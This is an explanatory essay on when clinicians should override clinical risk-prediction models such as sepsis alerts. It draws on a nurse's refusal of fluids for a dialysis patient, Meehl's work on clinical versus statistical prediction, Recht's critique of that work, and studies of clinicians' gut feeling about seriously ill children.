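# When clinicians should override a risk-prediction model

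## What does a risk model tell a clinician, and what counts as overriding it?

A clinical risk model is a formula or trained program that turns recorded facts about a patient into a probability or score for an outcome such as sepsis, bleeding, readmission or death. Hospitals use these models to help decide whom to watch, test, treat or admit. According to ONC, the federal office for health technology, 71% of US non-federal acute-care hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. A clinician overrides a model by making a decision contrary to its output. Clinicians may have reason to do so because they can see, hear and ask about things at the bedside that are missing from the records the model uses.

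Much of the dispute concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is very important. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) describes one clash. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine,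 a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This account comes from Hart. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case and said only that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of staff. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the developer of the alert as unknown. The magazine does not report whether the woman had sepsis.

The patient's catheter gave little reason to think the prediction was wrong. CDC's *Black and Hispanic Patients on Dialysis Have Higher Rates of Staph Bloodstream* (2023) reports that adults on dialysis were 100 times more likely than other adults to have a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus* in 2017–2020. CIDRAP's *CDC analysis finds more Staph bloodstream infections in Blacks, Hispanics* reports that access through a central venous catheter carried six times the risk of access through a fistula, a surgically joined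 artery and vein. *Sepsis in hemodialysis patients* (Abou Dagher, Harmouche and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 90 such patients at one hospital and found that infected dialysis catheters were the most common source of bacteria in the blood. So a clinician who learned only of the catheter should probably have thought sepsis more likely. Hart objected to the fluids, and he could have done so while fully accepting the risk estimate.

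The evidence on fluids is less one-sided than the story suggests. The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott and colleagues, 2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres per kilogram in the first three hours for sepsis with poor circulation, or about 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person. The panel rated the evidence as low in certainty and asked clinicians to consider the individual patient. It also cited a retrospective analysis in which patients who did not get that volume, including those with end-stage kidney disease, had higher odds of dying in hospital. According to the 2025 review *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, nobody has run a prospective study of fluids in dialysis patients, and several retrospective studies found no difference in intubation, length of stay or death between generous and sparing fluids. A 2016 protocol at Stanford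 Health Care gave dialysis patients the same 30 millilitres per kilogram, with urgent dialysis if they became overloaded. The physician's choice of drug is also open to question, because the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend norepinephrine over dopamine, on high-certainty evidence. Hart had a respectable reason to stop and involve a physician, but it is unknown whether the fluids would have hurt this patient.

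### From past cases to a risk estimate

Developers build a risk model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. A model for ovarian tumours makes a simple example. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, used six inputs: the patient's age, the tumour's diameter, the share of it that is solid, the level of a blood marker, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the ultrasound shows small projections with blood flow. In its plainest form such a model is a weighted sum,

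log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆,

where p is the probability of cancer, each x is an input and each b is a weight. A fitting procedure picks the weights that best match the past outcomes. For a new patient, the program puts her six values into the formula and solves for p.

Hospital sepsis models use far more information. The second version of the widely used model from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic records, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medications and procedures. Nothing outside the inputs can change the estimate. Unseen information is anything the clinician knows that is not among the inputs, and what counts as unseen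 can change as staff add to the record. If someone had already coded kidney failure for Hart's patient, a model of this type could have used it. But she had just arrived by ambulance, so the diagnosis may not have been in her record.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis. This means that of 100 patients with the same inputs, about 20 would develop sepsis. Suppose also that ten of the 100 have mottled skin, which is not one of the model's inputs, and that six of those ten develop sepsis. The risk is then 60% for patients with mottled skin and about 16% for the other 90, and all three figures are correct for the groups they describe. As Barreñada and colleagues put it, truly individual risks do not exist. Every patient belongs to indefinitely many groups, and the risk depends on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

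They also measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on how the model was built. They trained 59,400 versions of the ovarian model, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data. They then applied every version to the same 100 patients. Average performance across the group was very good. Yet even with 10,000 synthetic patients to train on, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. With a 10% risk as the cut-off for surgery, an average of 11% of the versions led to a different decision from the majority. The figure was 12% with only 400 training patients, so more data barely reduced the disagreement.

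The spread does not justify ignoring the estimate, because it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it gives no reason to think that the clinician's own guess is closer. Barreñada and colleagues themselves hold that a model can improve decisions across a population even though its estimates for individuals are unreliable.

One can check a model's calibration, the match between its estimated risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimate of 10% have the outcome. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not, and a model can be good at this but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a 2012 test of two heart-disease formulas on 2 million British patients. The two formulas ranked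 patients about equally well, but one overestimated risk. At the usual 20% cut-off, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated formula. Calibration is the performance measure that studies of machine-learning models most commonly omit, according to the 2026 review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

Calibration can fail when a hospital with fewer cases adopts the model, when treatment changes over the years, or when the developers fitted too complex a model to too little data. A model that is well calibrated overall can still be poorly calibrated for some patients. Of all patients with a 20% estimate, 20% might develop sepsis, but the rate might be 35% among those on dialysis. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy for every combination of inputs utopian.

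### From the estimate to an order

An estimate recommends nothing until someone chooses an action threshold, the risk above which a treatment, test or admission is judged worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, that is, when

p > H / (B + H).

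The 10% cut-off for ovarian tumours therefore implies that operating on a cancer does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. Patient data cannot determine whether nine is the right ratio, because that is a value judgment.

The same formula describes Hart's objection. Suppose that, for most patients, fluids do nine units of good if the patient has sepsis and one unit of harm if not. The threshold is then 10%. If failing kidneys triple the harm, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%, and it rises further if fluid in the lungs also reduces the benefit for a patient who does have sepsis. A woman with a 20% risk would then fall below the threshold, even though her estimated risk has not changed. But the argument needs a realistic figure for the harm, and the studies of dialysis patients do not provide one.

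An alert adds another threshold, which may have little to do with treatment. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organization chooses the score at which alerts appear. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the second version of Epic's adult model with the alert set at a score of 25 and found that only 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. A nurse who concludes that one of those patients probably does not have sepsis has not contradicted the model, since about six in seven flagged patients do not develop it. An alert with many false alarms can still be worth having if the response takes little effort, such as a second look, and some early-warning systems do appear to save lives. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reported that Johns Hopkins University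 credits the system it developed, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in May 2026, with cutting deaths by nearly 20%.

The protocol is what staff must do once the alert appears. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied children's emergency departments where a score above the threshold set off an alert on the nurse's screen, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the patient. At St. Rose, the alert led straight to an order for fluids, which is a much bigger step to base on the same kind of score.

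Staff who doubt an estimate may still have no choice about what they do next. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. How much choice staff have also depends on rank. Under Medicare's quality measure for sepsis care, a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant may order less than 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram after documenting a reason, and Quality Reporting Center (2024) lists renal failure among the acceptable reasons. The measure does not give ordinary bedside nurses that option. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but a physician had to replace the order.

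### Three grounds for departing

Clinicians depart from a model's output for different kinds of reasons, one of which is that the model is unreliable for the type of patient they are treating. Epic's pediatric sepsis model detected only 36% of 189 cases at eight New York facilities, and 22% of the cases among Black children, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's own. The figure for Black children is also rough, because it rests on only a fraction of the 189 cases. A doctor who knows about these missed cases has grounds to investigate a feverish child even when no alert has appeared, and that too can be an override. Performance can also vary by place. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found marked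 differences across four health systems in how well the second version of Epic's adult model performed. A hospital can check its own records for such weaknesses and fix the model, or switch it off for the patients for whom it performs poorly.

Another ground is that the patient's goals, or the harms of a mistake, differ from those built into the threshold. A person with a weak heart or failing kidneys may decline a large infusion after hearing its risks, and ICD10monitor's *Important Update* notes that Medicare then excludes the case from its sepsis measure. Others can check this ground too, since the patient can confirm what she wants and colleagues can argue over whether the harm is as large as the clinician believes.

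The remaining ground for overriding a model is unseen information, which causes most of the difficulty about overrides. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that records leave out, for example, how patients answer questions and how they walk. Such information can bear on the estimate, as mottled skin might, or on the treatment, as the catheter did. Hart's case therefore belongs partly under this ground and partly under the costs of error. It was unusually easy to judge because anyone who walked into the room could see the catheter.

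When a clinician overrides a model because it left something out, colleagues often cannot check that reason. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, described her sense that something is wrong with a patient this way: "It could be just the way their skin looks or feels to me." By the time anyone reviews the decision, the skin has changed and the record contains at most a sentence written by the person whose judgment is in question. Asking for a written reason does not help much if any reason will do, and the teaching site EB Medicine advises doctors that Medicare will accept whatever rationale they state for giving less fluid. Because a model always leaves something out, a clinician who is tired of alerts can give the same reason as one who has noticed a real warning sign. What the model left out can range from an easy case like the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken leg, a rare and plain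 fact outside the formula that clearly defeats its prediction, to a hunch.

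## Why did Paul Meehl advise overriding a formula only rarely?

Paul Meehl was a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who worked on a long-running dispute in his field about whether experts or statistics should predict how people will behave. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. Actuarial prediction applies a fixed rule based on how often the outcome occurred in past cases. In clinical judgement, a professional weighs the facts without such a rule. Meehl found that the rule was usually at least as accurate. He still thought professionals should sometimes override it, and in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he tried to identify those cases.

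Meehl compared ways of combining facts, whatever kind of facts they were. A doctor can weigh laboratory values by intuition, and a formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, once someone has coded it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had no objection to a formula that included a skilled clinician's rating. So someone can accept everything Meehl found and still value bedside observation.

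### The broken leg and the veteran

Suppose a sociologist's formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with 90%. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are rare, and none of the 750 people in the sociologist's sample had one.

Meehl named four features of the broken leg case that make it safe to overrule the formula. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. Its correlation with immobility is nearly perfect, and everybody's experience confirms it. It doesn't interact with other factors, since a man who loves films is just as immobile as one who doesn't. The prediction also rests on common sense rather than a doubtful theory.

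Few facts in a hospital pass all four tests. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw was an objective fact, but its link to harm from fluids is unproven, and another factor, urgent dialysis, can change the outcome.

Meehl contrasted the broken leg with the case of Jones, a veteran who is a candidate for psychotherapy. The formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of responding, but the staff want to exclude him because of their psychodynamic account of his hidden motives and conflicts. Unlike the broken leg, this account is an interpretation that other clinicians might reject, and its link to the outcome depends on a disputed theory.

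The clinic could look in its files for similar patients, but it might find only three. If the pattern doesn't predict failure and each patient had a 0.75 chance of success, two or more would still fail about 16% of the time. So two failures would not confirm the staff's theory, and one would not refute it. Even three failures would be weak evidence if somebody noticed the pattern only after reading the files, because every patient has so many features that some combination of them is bound to match past failures.

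The staff could reply that the evidence as a whole makes their reading of Jones probable, and that this is not a claim about frequency. Philosophers call this inductive probability, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Meehl took the idea seriously, but nobody had a way of calculating this probability for a case like Jones's. Two clinicians who disagreed about Jones could each claim that the evidence supported their reading, but neither could show it.

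Because a clinic sees few patients who share Jones's pattern, Meehl proposed tracking how often a clinician was right when calling any patient an exception. Each clinician would record predictions and confidence levels in advance, and someone would later check them against the outcomes. A clinician whose high-confidence disagreements with the formula had usually proved right could override it when equally confident again. Otherwise, the clinician's confidence should carry no weight. Meehl's 1954 book ends with the same idea: "always the actuary will have the final word."

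Keeping a record of how clinicians' predictions turn out need not take much work. Grove and Meehl thought a first-year trainee or a supervised clerk could do it, since clinicians make the predictions anyway. A harder problem is that when staff turn a patient away, nobody learns whether that patient would have responded to treatment. Meehl advised clinicians without a good record to override the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom."

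### What the comparisons found

Meehl based his caution on evidence going back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and past record, were in each man's favour. The count predicted reoffending well at the extremes. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men who had fewer than five.

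Meehl's book compares Burgess's count with predictions by two prison psychiatrists, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. They had also set aside an unknown number of men as doubtful, while the count covered everyone. Recht gives different figures for the count, 86% for success and 51% for failure, with ten favourable factors as the cut-off. On those figures, the count beat both psychiatrists at predicting success, and it beat the first and matched the second at predicting failure.

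In his 1954 book, Meehl found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one of them, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. By 1957 he had 27 studies. The formula was clearly better in 17 and about equal in ten, and the clinicians were clearly better in none. He admitted in the book that nearly all the early studies were about recovery from psychosis, reoffending or success in training, and that he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were.

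The later reviews were broader and had similar results. Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies that included medical diagnosis and prognosis. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in eight. A clear difference meant something like a hit rate of 60% against 50%. Neither training nor experience made much difference to how well clinicians did. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Recht also cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average.

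Grove and Meehl counted ties between clinicians and the formula in the formula's favor because a formula costs less to use than a case conference. That is fair when choosing between the two, but a tie does not show that a clinician who already has the formula's answer would do harm by departing from it.

### When the clinician knew more

The most useful comparisons for judging the effect of unseen information are those in which the clinicians had facts that the formula lacked. The clinicians had such facts in most of the 136 studies, and the formula never had more information than they did.

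Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 Minnesota freshmen, published in 1943, is a good example. A clerk predicted their grades with a formula that had two inputs, high-school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with actual grades, and the clerk's 0.70. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Grove and Meehl call the gap for men significant, though Meehl had written in his book that the two methods did not differ significantly. On either reading, the extra information did not make the counsellors more accurate than the formula.

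A larger study, by Melton, included 543 students and 14 counsellors, who talked to each student for 45 minutes to an hour before predicting. Eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than a two-input formula, and the other three beat it by margins too small to be significant. Meeting the person also helped little in parole. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of Pennsylvania interviewers who questioned prisoners and knew their records. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with how the men did in their first year out. A three-input formula reached 0.22, which is also poor. The study may understate the interviewers' accuracy, because it could follow only men the board released, and the board nearly always took the interviewer's advice.

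One reason knowing more might not help is that people can notice something useful and then combine it badly with everything else they know. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then an untreatable cancer, and also gave an overall judgement of severity for each slide. The overall judgements bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly.

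Another reason is that a fact that seems unusual is often common. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, tested this on the committee that admitted graduate students. The committee thought it was seeing only applicants above a cut-off for grades and test scores. Dawes secretly added some applicants from below the cut-off who had a particular strength that the scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to be admitted. For each one, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Similarly, a clinician may think it unusual that a patient looks so unwell, when most patients with that risk estimate look unwell.

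Doctors who have examined the patient have done better against formulas than counsellors and parole interviewers have. Dawes and colleagues mention two studies from 1989. In one, an intensive-care doctor who had taken the history and done a physical examination predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score based on vital signs, laboratory results and chronic illness. In the other, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that the examinations may have turned up valid signs that the formulas did not include. But in a study published in 1991, APACHE-III, a newer version of the score, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did. For diagnosing physical disease more generally, the few direct comparisons have rarely found prediction rules superior to doctors. Much of the difference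 comes from different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms.

The case against relying on a clinician's extra knowledge is strong when predicting grades or reoffending, but much weaker when predicting outcomes for sick people whom a doctor has just examined. Meehl's evidence came mostly from the first kind of prediction.

### From overall accuracy to overrides

Grove and Meehl used the overall results to draw a conclusion about overrides. Take a yes-or-no prediction. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the cases in which they disagree. If d is the share of cases in which they disagree, and r is the share of those disagreements in which the clinician is right, then

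clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × (2r − 1).

If a clinician and a formula disagree about a quarter of the patients, and the clinician is five percentage points less accurate overall, the clinician is wrong in 60% of the disagreements. Since clinicians have seldom been more accurate than formulas overall, Grove and Meehl concluded that the "broken legs" clinicians think they see, the exceptions that would justify an override, tend to be mistakes. They thought clinicians fail to see this because people remember the times when overriding the formula would have prevented an error and forget the times when it would have caused one.

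The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion goes too far, for a reason Grove and Meehl themselves gave a few pages later. Many disagreements arise because the clinician has weighed the ordinary facts poorly or inconsistently, not because of a special fact. Suppose that only ten of 100 disagreements involve a deliberate exception, and that the clinician is right in eight of those and in 32 of the other 90. Someone looking only at the total, 40 out of 100, would tell the clinician to stop making exceptions, which would make the clinician's predictions worse. The clinician would do better to follow the formula in the other 90 cases and keep making the ten exceptions.

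In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study of how often real cases looked like this, though they called the question very important. In most of the older research, clinicians made their predictions without seeing the formula's, so they were not overriding it.

In a few experiments, people saw the formula's answer before making their own judgments. Melton found that counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. Knowing the prediction helped the weaker counsellors catch up with the better ones. In 1968 Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, and they did worse than the rule. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen later ran a similar experiment on baseball awards. They gave people a rule that was right 70% of the time and told them so.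 Neither people who knew a lot about baseball nor those who knew less did as well as the rule. The more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians who overrode the formula less often might outperform it, but said this still needed proper study. The claim rests on a handful of experiments with personality tests and baseball players, and the hospital studies of later decades are a better guide to whether it holds for patients.

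### Is the contest rigged?

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the evidence and argues that it should not surprise anyone, because the rules of the comparison more or less guarantee the result.

Recht starts with a set of N patients. Each has recorded inputs x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster gives each patient a prediction p, and a scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, measures how bad that prediction was. The forecaster with the lowest average score wins. Recht then adds Meehl's condition that the forecaster may use only the inputs, so any two patients with the same inputs must get the same prediction.

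That condition allows one to sort the patients into groups with identical inputs. Let n(x) be the number of patients in the group with inputs x, and q(x) the fraction of them who have the outcome. The average score is then

Σ [n(x) / N] × { q(x) S(p(x), 1) + [1 − q(x)] S(p(x), 0) },

where the sum runs over all the groups. The forecaster can choose the best prediction for each group separately, and all that matters about the patients in a group is q(x). A common choice for S is the Brier score, (p − y)². With a little algebra, the part in curly brackets becomes

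(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. So the best prediction for a patient is the outcome rate among patients with the same inputs, and any other prediction makes the average worse. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people agree on how to score predictions, the best way to make them is already determined.

This proves less than Recht sometimes suggests. He writes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition", but q(x) is a rate known only after the outcomes are in. A real formula has to estimate it from earlier patients, and may do so badly if the data were sparse or the patients have changed. Recht himself warns that formulas become outdated. A clinician with the same inputs cannot beat q(x) but could certainly come closer to it than a bad formula does, and it took experiments to show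 that clinicians usually don't.

Recht writes, "The game is rigged because we organized the problem to be mechanical." He means both the fixed inputs and the scoring by averages, which need separate answers.

The derivation does favor the model, because it assumes that the clinician and the model use the same inputs. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a 20% risk of sepsis, six of the ten with mottled skin develop it, as do 14 of the other 90. A model that predicts 20% for everyone gets an average Brier score of 0.160, and no forecaster limited to the same inputs can do better. Under the same scoring rule, a clinician who looks at the skin and predicts 60% for the ten and about 16% for the rest improves the score to 0.142, because the clinician no longer has to treat all 100 patients alike.

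However, the advantage is easy to lose. If the clinician decides that mottled skin proves sepsis, gives those ten patients a 100% risk and leaves the others at 20%, the average score is 0.160, the same as if the clinician had never looked. This may be roughly what happened to the counsellors and interviewers who knew more than the formula and did no better. Nor can fixed inputs explain the clinicians' poor record, because in most of the studies clinicians were not restricted to the formula's inputs and still seldom beat it.

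Each real exception a clinician catches raises their average accuracy, but the average can hide how much these catches matter. If one patient in 1,000 has something as decisive as a broken leg, a clinician who spots it every time will raise overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which a study of a few hundred patients would never detect. Grove and Meehl did not accept that rare facts can therefore be ignored. They wrote that a wrong guess matters to the patient concerned, and that many different rare facts can together affect a sizeable number of people. Meehl's record would avoid the problem with averages by scoring the exceptions separately.

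Recht's deeper objection to averages is that a person affected by a decision cares about their own case, not the mean. Grove and Meehl have a persuasive answer. They imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who must choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. Anyone who wants to live would pick the first, even though there will be no second round and so no average. Recht makes a stronger point when he says that doctors and judges consider benefits left out of the score, such as a patient's own goals, because comparing predictive accuracy can't settle how much those benefits should count.

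When clinicians have information that the formula lacks, Recht's derivation no longer favours either side, and someone has to test whether they use it well. Dawes and colleagues point out that the result will be easier to interpret if the clinicians lose. If they win, they may have better judgment, or they may just have known about the mottled skin, in which case a formula with that input might have beaten them. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding the observation to the model to see whether it helps, and would include even an overall impression if the clinician can record it as a rating. They urge people to "use their heads to improve their models" rather than to correct the models' answers one patient at a time.

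A hospital could follow that advice for mottled skin by having nurses chart it for every patient and then refitting the model. But if a fact occurs only once in several thousand patients, there would be too few cases to estimate its weight, and a clinician would still have to rely on Meehl's four features or on a record of how often similar calls have been right.

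## What do clinicians notice that models miss, and does it predict outcomes?

Risk models miss mottled skin and broken legs for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a hospital can fix the gap.

### Why the model lacks a fact

The medical record usually omits how a patient walks or answers questions, and what is normal for that person. *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care* (2026) argues that a family doctor who has known someone for years can spot a small change in mood or ability, often before the patient meets any formal criteria for sepsis.

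The reasons for an action can go unrecorded too. Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, gives an example in her talk *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026). A nurse delays a patient's insulin because the meal has not arrived, and gives the patient crackers. A program analyzing the record can mistake this for a missed dose. In Rossetti's scenario, an AI system tasked with shortening hospital stays prompts a doctor to follow the protocol and give the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls critically low.

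Other facts reach the record too late. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys, can take hours or days to rise after kidney function falls, according to Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. A nurse who finds very little urine in a patient's urine bag may suspect a problem while creatinine is still normal, but may not chart the volume until the end of the shift.

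A fact can also be recorded only in free text. If a nurse types beside a blood-pressure reading that the patient "isn't himself", a model that uses only numbers and codes will miss it. Colleagues will probably miss it too, since *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that they rarely view such comments.

Sometimes a model misses a fact because its developers did not choose it as an input. An English project collected data on 8,394 children with coughs to build a prediction rule. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that the researchers did not ask parents whether they thought this illness was different from earlier ones. Any doctor can ask that question and record the answer in a tick box.

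Some facts are too rare for a model to learn from. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), a history of convulsions multiplied the odds that a doctor would feel uneasy about a child by about 80, but the data were so sparse that the true figure could plausibly lie between 6 and 1,051. Developers have the same difficulty when they try to weight a rare sign in a risk model.

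Better software can recover the nurse's comment, and a new tick box can capture the parents' answer. Clinicians' observation is hardest to replace for facts that are rare or that nobody writes down. Studies need to measure whether clinicians draw the right conclusions from those facts.

### Gut feelings about sick children

The best-known evidence comes from the Belgian study. In 2004, general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders recorded their clinical impression and gut feeling at the end of each child's consultation, before they had any test results. Clinical impression was whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness. Gut feeling was a sense that something was wrong, even if they could not say why. Of 3,890 children, 21 later spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

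The doctors had felt uneasy about 13 of these 21 children, and about 107 of the other 3,869. Unease was therefore about 22 times as common in children with a serious infection as in the others (a likelihood ratio of about 22). But serious infections were so rare that only one in nine of the children who worried the doctors had one.

In Van den Bruel and colleagues' study, doctors assessed 3,369 children as not seriously ill. Among these children, a gut feeling that contradicted the assessment had a likelihood ratio of 25.5 for serious infection (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82). The estimate rests on only two children, though it would make gut feeling a very strong warning sign if it held up. Six of the 3,369 had a serious infection, and doctors had felt uneasy about two of them and 44 of the children without one. The result may also be partly circular, because doctors more often referred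 children who worried them, and hospital tests may then have found infections that would otherwise have been missed.

The doctors' unease arose from ordinary observations that someone could record. In children whose assessment was reassuring, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high when the parents believed this illness was different. Drowsiness, fast breathing and a child who would not laugh also contributed.

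Turnbull and colleagues tested gut feeling on a larger scale and found that it added little predictive value. At 244 English practices, clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in about 20% of children with coughs. Within 30 days, 1.8% of those children were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection, compared with 0.7% of the rest. This difference nearly disappeared after adjusting for other signs, especially wheezing and recession, the drawing-in of the chest with each breath (adjusted odds ratio 1.11, interval 0.65 to 1.89). Gut feeling still strongly influenced treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who worried them and 26% of the others.

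The English result does not refute the Belgian one. The English clinicians reported gut feelings more than six times as often, so they probably meant something broader by the term. When Turnbull and colleagues narrowed the definition to children whom the clinician had also rated as only mildly ill, the odds ratio was 1.26, but the confidence interval of 0.38 to 4.13 does not rule out a sizeable effect. The outcomes also differed, since English children counted as cases if they were admitted to hospital with croup or a viral wheeze. Antibiotics might have kept some children out of hospital, though Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies in which antibiotics did not prevent admissions.

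The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding when to override a model. A doctor whose unease comes from a wheeze has no reason to override a model that already includes the wheeze. If the model doesn't include examination findings, the same unease may be worth acting on.

Two other studies looked at sicker children. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors' gut feeling predicted these infections only moderately well. It was also rarely the only sign of infection, since doctors had noted standard warning signs in 21 of the 23 children they were rightly worried about. *How good is our diagnostic intuition?* (Hoops, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) asked staff of a children's intensive care unit to predict the results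 of 135 blood cultures. Staff caught most of the infections, but only 28% of their positive predictions were right.

| Study | Judgement | Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Gut feeling, any child | 3,890 children | 62% | 97% | 22.4 |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Gut feeling despite a reassuring assessment | 3,369 children | 33% | 99% | 25.5 |
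| Turnbull and colleagues | Gut feeling, child with a cough | 8,377 children | 38% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Urbane and colleagues (2019) | Gut feeling, feverish child in emergency care | 162 children | 50% | 84% | 3.1 |
| Hoops and colleagues | Prediction of a positive blood culture | 398 predictions | 82% | 69% | 2.7 |

The ratios for coughs and blood cultures can be calculated from the counts in the two papers. Only the Belgian figures are high, and they come from a setting where doctors see hundreds of mildly ill children for each one with a serious infection.

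To dismiss an alert, a clinician needs the opposite feeling, that the patient is fine. In the Riga study, doctors felt reassured in 44 of the 115 cases without a serious infection and in only two of the 46 with one. Reassurance was thus 8.8 times as common in children without a serious infection, but the interval is wide, from 2.2 to 34.8, because doctors were wrongly reassured only twice. In the intensive care unit, 96% of negative predictions were right, but about 87% would have been right if every culture had been predicted to be negative.

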